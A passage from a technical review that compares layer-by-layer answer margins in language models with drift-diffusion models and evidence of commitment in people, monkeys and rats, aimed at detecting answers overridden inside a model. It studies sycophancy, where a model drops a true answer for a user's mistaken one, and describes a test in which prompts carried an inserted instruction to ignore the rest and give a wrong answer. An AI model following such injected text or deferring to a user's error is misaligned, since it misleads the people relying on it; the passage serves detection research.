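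The chance of a lead depends on what counts as noise. Some prompts are easier than others in every layer, and diffusion models of human decisions allow for such differences. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) describes a version in which the drift varies from trial to trial according to a normal distribution. These differences spread out the final margins without making any single path fluctuate. If they accounted for half of the variance of 8, only the other half would belong in the formula, and the chance of a lead of 1 would fall from 52% to 27%. If they accounted for all of it, every path would be a straight line from zero to −1.6, and a lead would never appear by chance. An experimenter who estimates the noise from the spread of final margins will therefore set the baseline too high and may dismiss real overrides. The estimate should come from how much each prompt's margin fluctuates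 from layer to layer.

### Where layers differ from moments in time

The mapping from layers to time is loose in several ways, and some of them affect the baseline.

Running the same prompt through the network twice produces the same trajectory, apart from tiny rounding differences. Randomness enters only when the software picks a word from the final probabilities, so "noise" in a layerwise model can only mean variation across prompts. The 29% in the example is a share of prompts, not each prompt's chance of a true answer. The 52% is also a rate for a set of prompts, and it will change if the researcher collects different ones. A psychologist can show a person the same stimulus a hundred times and get different responses. The equivalent for a language model would be a hundred rewordings of the same question.

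Layers also have different weights and do different jobs, so a constant drift is implausible. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) examined four models on four datasets and found that the ranking of the answer options settles at a fixed layer, which is layer 25 in the Qwen model it plots. If evidence accumulated at a rate that depended on the question, easy questions should settle earlier than hard ones. But the fixed layer may reflect how models handle answer letters more than how they reach decisions. The effect was sharper for letters and ordinary numerals than for roman numerals, and Wiegreffe and colleagues had already traced the choice of a letter to a particular depth in their work on symbol binding.

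A stronger test uses no answer letters. In a simple accumulator, a push has the same effect on the final total whenever it arrives. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, came close to testing this with 2,256 factual questions and four models. The hidden states of questions with the same answer, such as a particular country, converge on a shared region, and Rana calculated the centre of each region. The share of questions whose state was nearest the centre for the model's own answer jumped at one layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. Late in the network, moving the state of a wrongly answered question to the right answer's centre corrected the output in 83 to 97% of cases, against 2 to 4% for random moves of the same size. Before the jump, moves of that size almost never worked. The early layers apparently don't collect small amounts of evidence for the answer that later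 layers add to. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct retrieves no answer before layer 17.

Later layers may also amplify or shrink what earlier ones contributed. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) studied rewordings of questions that turned a model's right answers into wrong ones. The researchers measured how far the rewording had moved the hidden state halfway through a Qwen model, then used the local slope of the margin to project the effect forward. This projection was poor at predicting which answers would fail, scoring 0.683 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The margin on the original question alone scored 0.869, and combining it with the size of the halfway shift and how much the shift grew afterwards raised the score to 0.907. Changes after the halfway point evidently matter, and measuring an early shift can't replace measuring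 them.

The baseline formula also assumes that successive changes in the margin are independent, which is probably false. Copy-suppression heads respond to what earlier heads have written, which would make a rise more likely to be followed by a fall. Several layers may also retrieve the same fact, which would make a rise more likely to be followed by another rise. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses measures that could help, including whether successive updates to the hidden state point in similar directions and whether a layer reinforces or contradicts the computation so far. But these measures describe the whole state, and two updates can be unrelated overall while both favour helium. A more direct check is the correlation across prompts between the margins at layers 20 and 32, which should be $\sqrt{20/32}$, or about 0.79, if the changes are independent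 and equal in size. A much higher correlation would suggest lasting differences between prompts, and a much lower one would suggest that later layers partly undo or outweigh earlier ones.

Finally, the margin's scale changes with depth. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) points out that GPT-2 returns a normalised final state but unnormalised middle states, so raw margins drop sharply at the end without any increase in errors. The drift would then appear to turn negative at the last layer on every prompt where the truth was ahead. Dividing each layer's margins by their typical size on control prompts would help correct for the change in scale, but not for a readout that is biased towards one answer.

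A more flexible model could give every layer its own drift and noise. That removes the objection about different weights, but such a model can reproduce any average trajectory exactly, so a good fit to the average would not be evidence for it. It would have to be tested on other predictions, such as how many individual prompts reverse or what happens when an experimenter shifts the state at a given layer.

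### What researchers have fitted

The nearest thing to a diffusion model of layers comes from Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into pieces of 50 tokens, ran thousands of them through the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, and recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer. The states moved together along a common path. The researchers could predict a state several layers ahead by rotating and stretching the whole cloud of states, plus a random error:

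$$h_{t+\tau} = R_{t+\tau}\,\Lambda_{t,\tau}\,R_t^{\top}h_t + w, \qquad w_i \sim N\!\left(0,\ \alpha e^{\lambda(t+\tau)}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the layer, $\tau$ is the number of layers ahead, the $R$ matrices rotate, $\Lambda$ stretches, and $w$ is the error, with the same variance in every coordinate $i$. The drift is linear, and the error is close to normal with a mean of zero. A classifier told predicted states from real ones with only 46 to 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The pattern broke down in a network with random weights, so it is a product of training. Sarfati and colleagues stress that each trajectory is deterministic and that the random term represents the part the linear prediction misses.

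Their estimate of $\lambda$ for GPT-2 medium is 0.18, so the variance of the error grows by about 20% per layer. In Llama 2 7B it grows by about 31%. If the noise in the margin grew at the GPT-2 rate, two thirds of it would arrive in the last six of 24 layers. Chance reversals would then cluster near the end of the network, where a researcher would expect an override. The final rescaling may cancel some of this growth, but nobody seems to have checked how much.

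This model has limitations. It describes a cloud of states, and it could get the cloud right while getting every individual path wrong. The size of its errors also depended on the layer being predicted and hardly at all on how far ahead the prediction reached, whereas independent errors would add up over more layers. Sarfati and colleagues nonetheless turn the result into a diffusion equation, in which the noise does add up. Errors at the last layer of Mistral 7B and of two small Llama 3.2 models were also much larger than expected. A detector must identify late reversals, so a model that fails at the last layer is of limited use for detecting them.

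Sarfati and colleagues modelled the hidden state as a whole and didn't compare true answers with false ones. No published work appears to fit a full accumulation model, with a starting point, drift and noise, to the layer-by-layer margin between a true answer and its rival. Hu and colleagues' work is similar, but they calculate summary measures and don't fit a model of how the margin changes. The three-way comparison above is therefore a proposal that researchers could test with trajectories they already have.

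More work exists on how models combine evidence across the text they read. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on tasks whose best possible answer depends on a log-likelihood ratio, the quantity that Wald's test adds up. The correlation between the logit lens readout and the true ratio rose across the layers, so a margin can sometimes be a fair estimate of the evidence. In one task, the network summed contributions from several heads in the first layer. That sum runs over heads and input positions within a single layer and doesn't build up across layers.

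Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, borrowed a method from research on human decisions. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They then estimated how much a letter at each position affected the final preference:

$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_i + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the final difference between the two answers' scores, $x_i$ is +1 or −1 for the two target letters and 0 for any other, and $w_i$ is the weight of position $i$. A perfect counter gives every position the same weight. When the models answered directly, they gave a little extra weight to the first letters, very little to the middle and a great deal to the last few, and on the whole they did about as well as guessing. When they reasoned first, the weights became nearly equal, apparently because the models recounted the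 letters in writing.

A leaky accumulator would also favour recent evidence, but Xue and colleagues caution that the weights only describe how input relates to output and don't show that the model contains an accumulator. Their result still suggests that, in a misleading prompt, a false example or a user's remark will count for more when it comes last, as the correct example did in Liu's experiment.

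Accumulation over the text may better describe models that reason before answering. Duszenko and colleagues trained probes to predict agreement with a mistaken user from the 30 tokens before the decisive sentence. The last five tokens improved the predictions five to eight times as much per token as the first five, which a constant drift doesn't obviously produce. However, the probes measure how predictable agreement is across many responses, so the margin on any single response may follow a different curve.

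Vision researchers have gone further in deriving response times from network computation. RTNet and RTify, both published in 2024, take a variable number of steps to reach a decision, and their developers compare that number with human response times. RTNet repeats a noisy computation until the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023) derives a response time from a network that processes the same image repeatedly, and describes earlier attempts that varied the number of layers. These systems can resemble human decisions because their designers gave them repeated steps and, in RTNet's case, random noise and a threshold, so their success is little evidence that an ordinary language model decides in the same way.

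### Conformity in people

The closest human parallel to sycophancy comes from experiments in which people make a visual judgement after learning what others chose. Psychologists have fitted diffusion models to data from these experiments to test whether other people's opinions shift the starting point or bias the drift. A shifted starting point means people lean towards the group's answer and then weigh the evidence as usual, while a biased drift means the group's opinion changes how they take in the evidence.

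Germar and colleagues published the first such analysis in 2014. In two experiments, they found that social influence changed people's uptake of evidence, but saw no sign that people adjusted their decision criteria. A 2016 follow-up again found biased uptake, even on trials where people didn't conform.

Toelch, Panizza and Heekeren (2018) got the opposite result in *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias*. Their 69 participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, while arrows showed what two other players had supposedly chosen. People did better when the arrows were correct and worse when they were incorrect, and in the fitted models this effect came from the starting point. Seeing the others' choices did not by itself change the drift. The drift fell only when the experimenters also gave participants a rule to decide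 against the others, and mainly when breaking the rule could cost the other players money.

Toelch and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how reliable the other people were. In their own experiment, the arrows were about as accurate as the participants, so leaning towards them made sense. In the experiments by Germar and colleagues, the others were no better than chance, so any influence probably came from pressure to conform. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between studies that differed in other ways too. Toelch and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the arrows and dots appeared at the same time, they can't tell which the participants took in first.

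Later results are mixed, with more of them pointing to the drift:

- In *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, a partner's choice clearly affected the drift in both experiments. The effect on the starting point was less certain, and in the first experiment the 95% interval only just included zero.
- *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children* found that advice shifted the starting point in younger children and the drift in those aged 12 to 14. In autistic children the direction of the advice had no significant effect on the drift.
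- In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, people saw a quicker partner's choice while still deciding. Less cautious people gave it more weight (a social drift of 0.58, against 0.40 for the more cautious). The model treats a partner's choice as a contribution to the drift, however, so this isn't independent evidence against a shifted start.

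For language models, the published averages look more like a biased drift than a shifted starting point. A literal shift in the starting point would put the rival answer well ahead from the first layer, but no answer leads that early in the Llama model that Chen and colleagues studied. Instead, the heads that normally retrieve the right answer encode the user's answer, which resembles the biased uptake that Germar and colleagues describe. However, the user's remark reaches the answer position before any answer does, and a psychologist might reasonably call that an initial lean, which a lens that shows only answers would not show.

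The order of events also differs between people and transformers. A person who hears an opinion halfway through a decision has already weighed some evidence without it, which is how a late switch naturally arises in people. A transformer receives the whole prompt at the first layer, including a remark that comes last. Pressure can therefore act late in the network only if the heads that carry it to the answer are in late layers. Most false induction heads are, whereas the main heads for user opinions are in earlier layers.

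## Commitment and changes of mind in people, animals and networks

Researchers say that a person or animal has committed to a choice once further evidence no longer changes it. Commitment can come well before any visible response, since a monkey may settle on "left" and then sit still for a second until a signal lets it move. To find out when the monkey committed, an experimenter has to alter the evidence at different times and see when the alterations stop affecting the choice. If the true answer leads at layer 20 of a language model, a similar test could show whether that lead amounts to commitment.

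### When evidence stops counting

Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, trained two monkeys to watch a patch of moving dots and then look towards a target on the left or right. On each trial up to 51.2% of the dots moved together in one direction and the rest moved at random. The dots stayed on for 80 to 1,500 milliseconds, and the monkeys couldn't predict when they would vanish.

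If the monkeys had added up all the motion they saw, four times the viewing time would have halved the strength of motion they needed for the same accuracy. This is because the signal grows in proportion to the viewing time, while the noise grows only with its square root. The monkeys kept close to this rule for about 420 milliseconds. After that, longer viewing helped much less than this rule predicts.

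Either a leak or a bound could explain this. If early evidence leaks away, the last part of the stimulus should influence the choice most. If the monkey stops gathering evidence once it has enough, the first part should. Kiani and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,811 long trials with no net motion, where the dots still drifted slightly left or right by chance. The early drifts affected the monkeys' choices more than the late ones.

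They then added a weak 200-millisecond pulse of motion at a random time on every trial with one of the monkeys. Across all trials, a pulse shifted the choices as much as an extra 1.3 percentage points of coherent motion would have. On trials of at least 700 milliseconds, early pulses had the largest effect, while pulses in the third and fourth quarters of the range of start times had no detectable effect (shifts of 0.2 and −0.1 points, each with an error of 0.4). The monkey apparently committed before the dots vanished and ignored the later motion, although it had to keep watching.

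A monkey whose attention faded during long trials would show much the same pattern. But recordings from 51 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in planning eye movements, give some reason to prefer the bound as the explanation. When the motion was brief, the monkeys tended to respond later on trials where the neurons' firing took longer to reach a fixed level. Kiani and colleagues also point out that a bound needn't be an explicit threshold. A network of neurons that settles into one of two stable states would similarly stop responding to evidence.

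### Reversals after the hand has moved

People sometimes reverse a choice after they have begun to act on it. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) had three people judge the direction of moving dots and push a handle towards a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On some trials the hand set off towards one target, then curved round to the other. Most of these reversals corrected a mistake, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at its start.

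The participants saw nothing new after they started moving, so the evidence that changed their minds must have reached their eyes earlier. Resulaj and colleagues estimate that participants spent 300 to 400 milliseconds of each response seeing the dots and starting the hand, rather than deciding. The brain was therefore still processing the last few hundred milliseconds of the dots' motion when the hand set off, so that motion came too late to affect the first choice but could still change it.

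Chance fluctuations in the dots support this explanation. Motion early in a trial tended to favour the first choice. On trials with a reversal, motion just before the hand moved tended to favour the final choice. If people had only reconsidered the early evidence, or had mixed up the two targets, the late motion would not have mattered.

In the best-fitting model, evidence continues to accumulate after reaching the first bound, until it reaches a second, "change-of-mind" bound or time runs out. For all three people, the second bound lay on the opposite side of zero, so contrary evidence had to do more than cancel the evidence for the first choice before they changed their minds. A model without this requirement, in which people chose whichever side was ahead once all the evidence had accumulated, predicted too many changes of mind.

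Two of the participants also did the task under instructions to respond more slowly. Their first choices became more accurate, and they changed their minds less often. The frequency of reversals therefore depends partly on how early one takes the first answer, whether from a person or from a model through a lens. Comparing the final answer with the leading answer at layer 12 will usually give more reversals than comparing it with the one at layer 25, whatever the later layers do.

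Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, extended the task to confidence. They gave four people two targets on each side. The safe target won or lost one point, and the risky one won two points or lost three. If $p$ is the probability of being right, the risky target pays better when

$$2p - 3(1-p) > p - (1-p)$$

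which means when $p$ is above two thirds. The fitted model put the participants' own thresholds between 0.71 and 0.78, so they were slightly cautious.

The participants changed target in mid-movement on 2.0 to 8.8% of trials, and they revised their confidence more often than their judgement of direction. Again, about 400 milliseconds of motion had arrived too late to affect the first choice. People tended to move from the safe target to the risky one when this late motion supported their choice, and to move to the safe target or change their judgement of direction when it opposed their choice.

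In the model, confidence depends on how far ahead the winning side is and how long the decision took. A quick win is better evidence of an easy question than a slow win by the same amount. Versions that used only the lead or only the time fitted far worse. Van den Berg and colleagues conclude that reaching the first bound ends the deliberation needed to start a response, but not all deliberation. Commitment is therefore always to something in particular, and these people had committed to starting a movement but not yet to where it would end.

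### Ramps and steps

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a choice builds up gradually in the brain or appears all at once. The firing of LIP neurons, averaged over many trials, ramps up before a monkey chooses one target and down before it chooses the other. The average would ramp whether a neuron's firing rate changed gradually on each trial or jumped suddenly at a different time on each trial. For years most researchers took the ramp to be accumulating evidence.

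In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted stepping and ramping models to single trials from 40 LIP neurons. The stepping model fitted 31 of the neurons better. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in six. The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than the neuron's spike count did.

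In their *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued that the comparison between stepping and ramping models was biased against ramping. The monkey's accuracy in those data didn't improve as viewing time rose from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so the animal probably used only a short stretch of the motion, perhaps 70 to 300 milliseconds long, and could have started at any point. The stepping model allowed the change to come at any time, but the ramping model required the ramp to begin at a fixed time. A short ramp that starts at an unpredictable time looks much like a step. They also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence. LIP neurons changed their firing by a graded amount after each shape, which a single jump can't explain.

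In their *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Latimer and colleagues replied that the criticisms concerned extrapolations they had never made. *Cause for pause* (2016) then argued that a ramping model fits about half the neurons better if it includes a lower limit on firing rates. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski and colleagues, 2019) extended both the stepping and ramping models and found that each fit a substantial share of the neurons better than the other did.

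A single neuron fires too irregularly to reveal much on one trial, so it helps to record many at once. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time in two monkeys and combined each population's activity into one weighted sum. On single trials the sum wandered up and down. Its spread across trials grew with time, and its earlier and later values were correlated much as they would be in a random walk with drift. Three ways of choosing the weights gave similar traces. One of them was fitted to straight ramps, but it did not require the sum to wander. The sum was also related to the monkeys' choices and response times.

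This is good evidence that something like a drift-diffusion process occurs within single decisions, at least at the level of the neural population. It doesn't rule out steps in individual neurons, because many neurons stepping at different moments on the same trial could add up to a gradual change, as Latimer and colleagues had already noted.

The dispute matters for plots of the average margin across layers, because a smooth rise from layer 15 to layer 25 could come from prompts that each jump at a single layer, at different depths. But the average can jump between two neighbouring layers only if the margins on individual prompts change a lot between those layers.

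### When a rat stops listening

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode underlie perceptual decision-making*, estimated the time of commitment on individual trials. Twelve rats listened to random clicks from the left and right and turned to the side with more clicks, while probes recorded hundreds of neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum. The silences between clicks allowed the researchers to separate the clicks' effect on neural activity from changes that arose within the activity itself.

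They summarised the activity as a point with two coordinates and used a neural network to learn how the point moved. At first the clicks drove most of the movement. Later the clicks had little effect, and the brain's internal dynamics moved the point towards one of two end states, which correspond to the two choices. The point also turned by nearly a right angle, from the line along which evidence accumulated to the line between the two end states.

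Luo and colleagues then built a simpler model that switches from one phase to the other when the evidence reaches a bound, and used it to infer when each switch occurred. Clicks after the inferred time no longer affected the rat's choice, as the definition of commitment requires. But when the researchers lined the trials up by the start of the sound instead, clicks seemed to matter about equally throughout, because the rats committed at different times and averaging across trials hid the change. In one analysis, the method found a commitment time on only about a third of the trials.

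Because of this change of direction, a readout aligned with the final choice would show little while evidence was still building up along the other direction. The logit lens similarly reads every layer along the directions that the last layer uses. If a transformer also holds its evidence in one direction and its answer in another, relevant evidence may have built up in the middle layers even when the margin there is flat.

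Recordings from different brain regions can also suggest different accounts of how the same kind of decision forms. DePasquale, Brody and Pillow (2024), in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, analysed 141 neurons from 11 rats doing the click task, and fitted a separate accumulation model to each of three regions. In the frontal orienting fields, early clicks counted most, and the model's low bound often stopped the accumulation early. In the anterior-dorsal striatum, accumulation was nearly perfect, and the provisional choice switched sides more often during the trial. No region's model matched the one that best described the rats' choices.

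Each rat contributed neurons from only one region, so the comparison between regions is also a comparison between rats. Models fitted to the choices alone showed no significant difference in how the groups weighted early and late clicks, which makes it less likely that differences between the rats explain the result. Someone recording only from the striatum would see a lot of wavering and might wrongly conclude that the whole animal kept changing its mind. A researcher who reads the margin from one attention head could make the same mistake about a language model.

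When a rat's striatal activity crosses from left to right while the clicks are still playing, the rat has not yet acted on either choice, whereas the people in Resulaj and colleagues' experiment were already moving a hand toward their first choice when they reversed it. Researchers call both "changes of mind". *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind* (Kiani, Cueva and colleagues, 2014) uses the term for shifts in recorded activity on single trials.

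### What would count as commitment in a transformer?

The easiest measure is the depth of the last reversal, meaning the last layer at which the margin changes sign. Deng's "commit layer" is similar. But such a measure only describes a trajectory after the fact, and it will give a number even if no commitment ever happens in the network.

A random walk shows the problem. Suppose the margin starts at zero and has no drift, so that it wanders aimlessly from the first layer to the last. A standard result for continuous random walks gives the probability that its last change of sign falls within the first fraction $x$ of the layers:

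$$P(\text{last reversal before } x) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}$$

For $x = 0.1$ this is about 20%, so the answer would seem settled within the first tenth of the network on about one prompt in five, and by the midpoint on half of the prompts. But a modest push at any later layer could still have reversed it.

Testing for commitment therefore requires an intervention at each layer. One option is to change what the later layers can read. In the helium example, an experimenter could let the model run normally up to layer $\ell$ and then block all later attention heads from reading the user's remark. If blocking doesn't change the answer, the remark has had its full effect by layer $\ell$. To check that no other evidence could matter, the experimenter would also have to swap in a different remark at that layer. Changing what the later layers can read is the closest match to a pulse of motion,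 because it alters the evidence without directly changing the developing answer.

The patching results in *Not Just RLHF* suggest what such a test might find. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the misleading content seems to reach the answer position before any answer leads. Any later reversal would then come mostly from processing information already there, much as the people who changed direction did so using evidence they had already received but not yet processed.

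The other option is to edit the hidden state at the answer position. The model computes its output from the last hidden state, so a large enough edit there will always change the answer, and no layer would count as the point of no return. This test can therefore identify commitment only if it restricts the size and direction of the edit.

### Moving the state before and after the answer appears

Rana's moves between answer centres were edits of this second kind, made at seven depths on ordinary factual questions with nothing misleading in them. Each centre was the average hidden state of the training questions to which the model gave that answer. The share of new questions whose state was closest to the centre for the model's own answer jumped at one layer:

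| Model | Layer of the jump | Share before | Share at the jump | Wrong answers corrected at 90% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 (47%) | 32% | 71% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 (62%) | 35% | 83% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 (62%) | 35% | 74% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 (71%) | 28% | 67% | 94% |

These are shares of a whole set of questions, so a jump means that the states for many questions became closest to the right centre at the same layer. The states may still have moved gradually, since states that drift steadily towards their centres could all become closest to the right one at about the same depth. They kept gathering more tightly for about ten layers after the jump. For sports, the only answers that aren't names, the jump was 7 to 19 percentage points, compared with 41 to 52 for countries, cities and languages.

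The states already held some information before the jump. When Rana shuffled the answers, only 6 to 8% of states matched. A readout based on the spelling of the question reached 11 to 18%, perhaps because a name can hint at a nationality. The 28 to 35% in the table is well above both, so the model had added information by then, but it may have been general knowledge about the name rather than the answer itself.

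To find out whether the centres matter to the model, Rana took questions that it answered wrongly and changed the state at one layer to

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

where $h$ is the original state, $c_{\text{right}}$ is the centre for the right answer and $c_{\text{given}}$ is the centre for the wrong answer that the model gave. Before the jump, this corrected 0 to 1% of the wrong answers. After it, later moves worked better, up to the rates in the table.

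The early moves were smaller (3 to 5% of the state's length, compared with 42 to 49% late in the network), but size doesn't fully explain the difference. In Llama-3.2-1B, moving the state by 17% of its length corrected 36% of the wrong answers at the layer of the jump, but at most 2% at earlier layers. Even moving it by 44% at those earlier layers corrected at most 4%, the same as a random move of that size.

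The monkey's choices could be influenced early in a trial but not later, whereas the model's answers were almost impossible to steer early on and easy to change near the end. Resistance to steering therefore can't measure commitment in the model, because the model would then be most committed before it had an answer.

A pulse of motion gave the monkey evidence, which its brain still had to turn into a choice. Rana's late move instead adds the difference between the states that normally precede two answers, at a point where few layers remain. Rana acknowledges that this may just write the new answer into the state. Similarly, stimulating a monkey's brain to move its eyes just before it responded would change the response, but wouldn't show that the monkey had been undecided. The success of late moves therefore doesn't show that the model's answer is still undecided at that depth.

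The failure of early moves is harder to interpret. Rana suggests, but hasn't tested, that the answer reaches the final position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there. Layers add to the hidden state, so a later layer would have to cancel or outweigh the earlier move. The difference between two early centres may instead represent only something that correlates with the answers, such as whether a name sounds Spanish. In *MicroLens*, pushes along the logit lens's direction for a capital city worked from layer 7 onwards, which suggests that an early edit can survive if it points in a direction that affects the output. The two studies used different models and push sizes, so the comparison is loose. Adding the difference between two late centres at an early layer of Rana's models would be a direct test.

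Some of the wrong answers in this study may have been overtaken answers even though nobody misled the model. In the three larger models, more than half of the wrong answers were near misses, meaning that the model chose the right option when the same question was multiple choice. For near misses, the median rank of the right answer's centre at the jump was first or second, depending on the model. Where it was first, the right answer's centre was the closest one on at least half of the near misses, yet the model still answered wrongly. Rana doesn't report how many of these reversed at later layers, and being closest to a centre isn't the same as having a positive margin, but these questions would be worth checking for overtaken answers.

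The rank of the right answer's centre distinguished near misses from real gaps in knowledge much better than the model's confidence did. The rank scored 0.75 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the words in the reply, scored 0.49 to 0.66. The reply can therefore give little sign that the right answer was a close competitor.

### How far the comparison goes

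| | People and animals | Nearest equivalent in a transformer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and layer | Evidence builds up over milliseconds, and hard decisions can take longer | The hidden state changes from one layer to the next | Every prompt passes through the same number of layers, and each layer has its own weights |
| Bound | Enough evidence for one side ends the decision and can start a response | The last layer, which works as a deadline | No lead at a middle layer stops the process, however large it is |
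| New evidence | Dots or clicks that continue to arrive | Information that later attention heads bring from the prompt | The whole prompt is there from the start, and an edit to the state may supply an answer instead of evidence |
| Reversal | A hand turns towards the other target, or recorded activity changes sides | The margin changes sign between layers | The model has not begun to respond when the margin changes sign |
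| Confidence | Depends on the size of the lead and the time taken | The size of the margin, or the probability of the answer | Time taken can't differ between prompts, and some late neurons change the probability without changing the answer |

The deadline has a counterpart in animal experiments. In the model in *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence*, if the dots vanish before the evidence reaches a bound, the choice is whichever side has more evidence.

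A true answer that leads in the middle layers is therefore closer to a leaning before commitment than to a decision that the model later revoked. Resulaj and colleagues' participants had already reached a bound and begun to move their hands, and they needed more than a bare reversal of the evidence to change direction. A margin of +0.3 at layer 20 triggers nothing, and there is no evidence that later layers need anything extra to overturn it. It is more like the activity in a rat's striatum that favours the left while the clicks are still playing.

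To show that a model revoked a decision, an experiment would have to show that the answer had become resistant to change before it was lost. For example, replacing the user's remark with another at layer 20 might not change which answer led for the next several layers, until a few late attention heads put the other answer ahead. None of the experiments on misleading prompts has shown this. The first word of the reply is a better candidate for a response that has begun, because the model can't delete it and every later word depends on it. A model that writes "helium" and then corrects itself to "hydrogen" has changed its mind in much the same sense as the person whose hand turned round.

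## Detecting an overridden answer in practice

A researcher studying the helium question knows that helium is right, and so knows which margin to follow, but someone using a chat model usually doesn't know the answer. In everyday use, a detector can therefore only show that the model favoured one answer in its middle layers and gave a different one. The early favourite may have been true, but it may also have been a wrong guess that later layers corrected, or a default such as "A" or "positive". Even Rana's signal for near misses, which was more informative than the model's confidence, requires knowing the right answer.

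A detector of this kind can score each prompt by the largest lead that any other answer had over the final one:

$$S = \max_{\ell\in M,\ a\neq f}\big(z_{\ell,a}-z_{\ell,f}\big)$$

where $f$ is the model's final answer, $a$ is any other candidate, $z_{\ell,a}$ is the logit of $a$ as a lens reads it at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is a set of middle layers. Taking layers 3 to 6 of the earlier eight-layer example, $S$ is 1.1 for pressured A, where the true answer is overtaken, and −0.1 for pressured B, where it is pre-empted. The detector would flag A and miss B. Since the published averages for sycophancy look mostly like B, a detector of reversals would probably miss much of it.

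### Trajectories as detectors

Belrose and colleagues tested whether tuned-lens trajectories could be used to detect tampered prompts. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an inserted instruction to ignore the rest of the prompt and output a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every option at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to the trajectories from normal prompts only. As a baseline, they measured how far the hidden state at one middle layer was from the states on normal prompts.

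The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random tampered prompt above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The lens columns show the higher AUROC of the two outlier detectors, which slightly overstates how well the lenses perform.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | One-layer baseline | Accuracy, normal → tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
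| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

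Tuned-lens trajectories were almost perfect on five of the nine tasks, but the baseline equalled or beat them on eight. The baseline doesn't measure which answer is ahead, so its success suggests the tampered prompts were easy to recognise as unusual. The experiment didn't include a mistaken remark from a user, which is much more ordinary than an order to disregard the prompt.

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, measured how much a trajectory's level and movement each contribute to recognising unsafe prompts, using nine models with about one to 70 billion parameters. They computed margins between "safe" and "unsafe" at each layer, then summarised each trajectory by its level (such as the final margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side), its movement towards the unsafe side, and its shape (such as the first layer where it crossed to that side).

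The level of the margin alone gave an AUROC of 0.954, and all the features together gave 0.955. Movement alone scored 0.900 and shape alone 0.851, both below the 0.941 of the best single layer. On three difficult benchmarks, each left out of training in turn, adding movement to level raised the share of unsafe prompts caught slightly, from 29.8% to 30.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. An unsafe prompt needn't involve any reversal, so crossings could still matter more for detecting overrides. But a detector built on reversals should beat one that uses only the level of the margin.

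In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga tested truth more directly by asking six Llama and Qwen models whether statements were true or false. They used the logit lens to follow the scores of "true", "yes", "correct" and their opposites across layers. A small neural network then judged each statement from these scores, and was tested only on subjects absent from its training data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the network was 90.7% accurate, a probe of the full hidden state was 90.5% accurate, and the model's own answers were 90.0% accurate, so the scores added little. They added far more for Llama-3.2-1B, where the network was 73.9% accurate and the model's own answers were 50.8% accurate.

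Lee and Yoshinaga also found that "true" tended to rise earlier than "false", whether or not the statement was true. When a model correctly rejects a false statement, "true" may therefore lead at first and then fall behind "false". A detector that treated every lost lead as an override would wrongly flag these correct answers.

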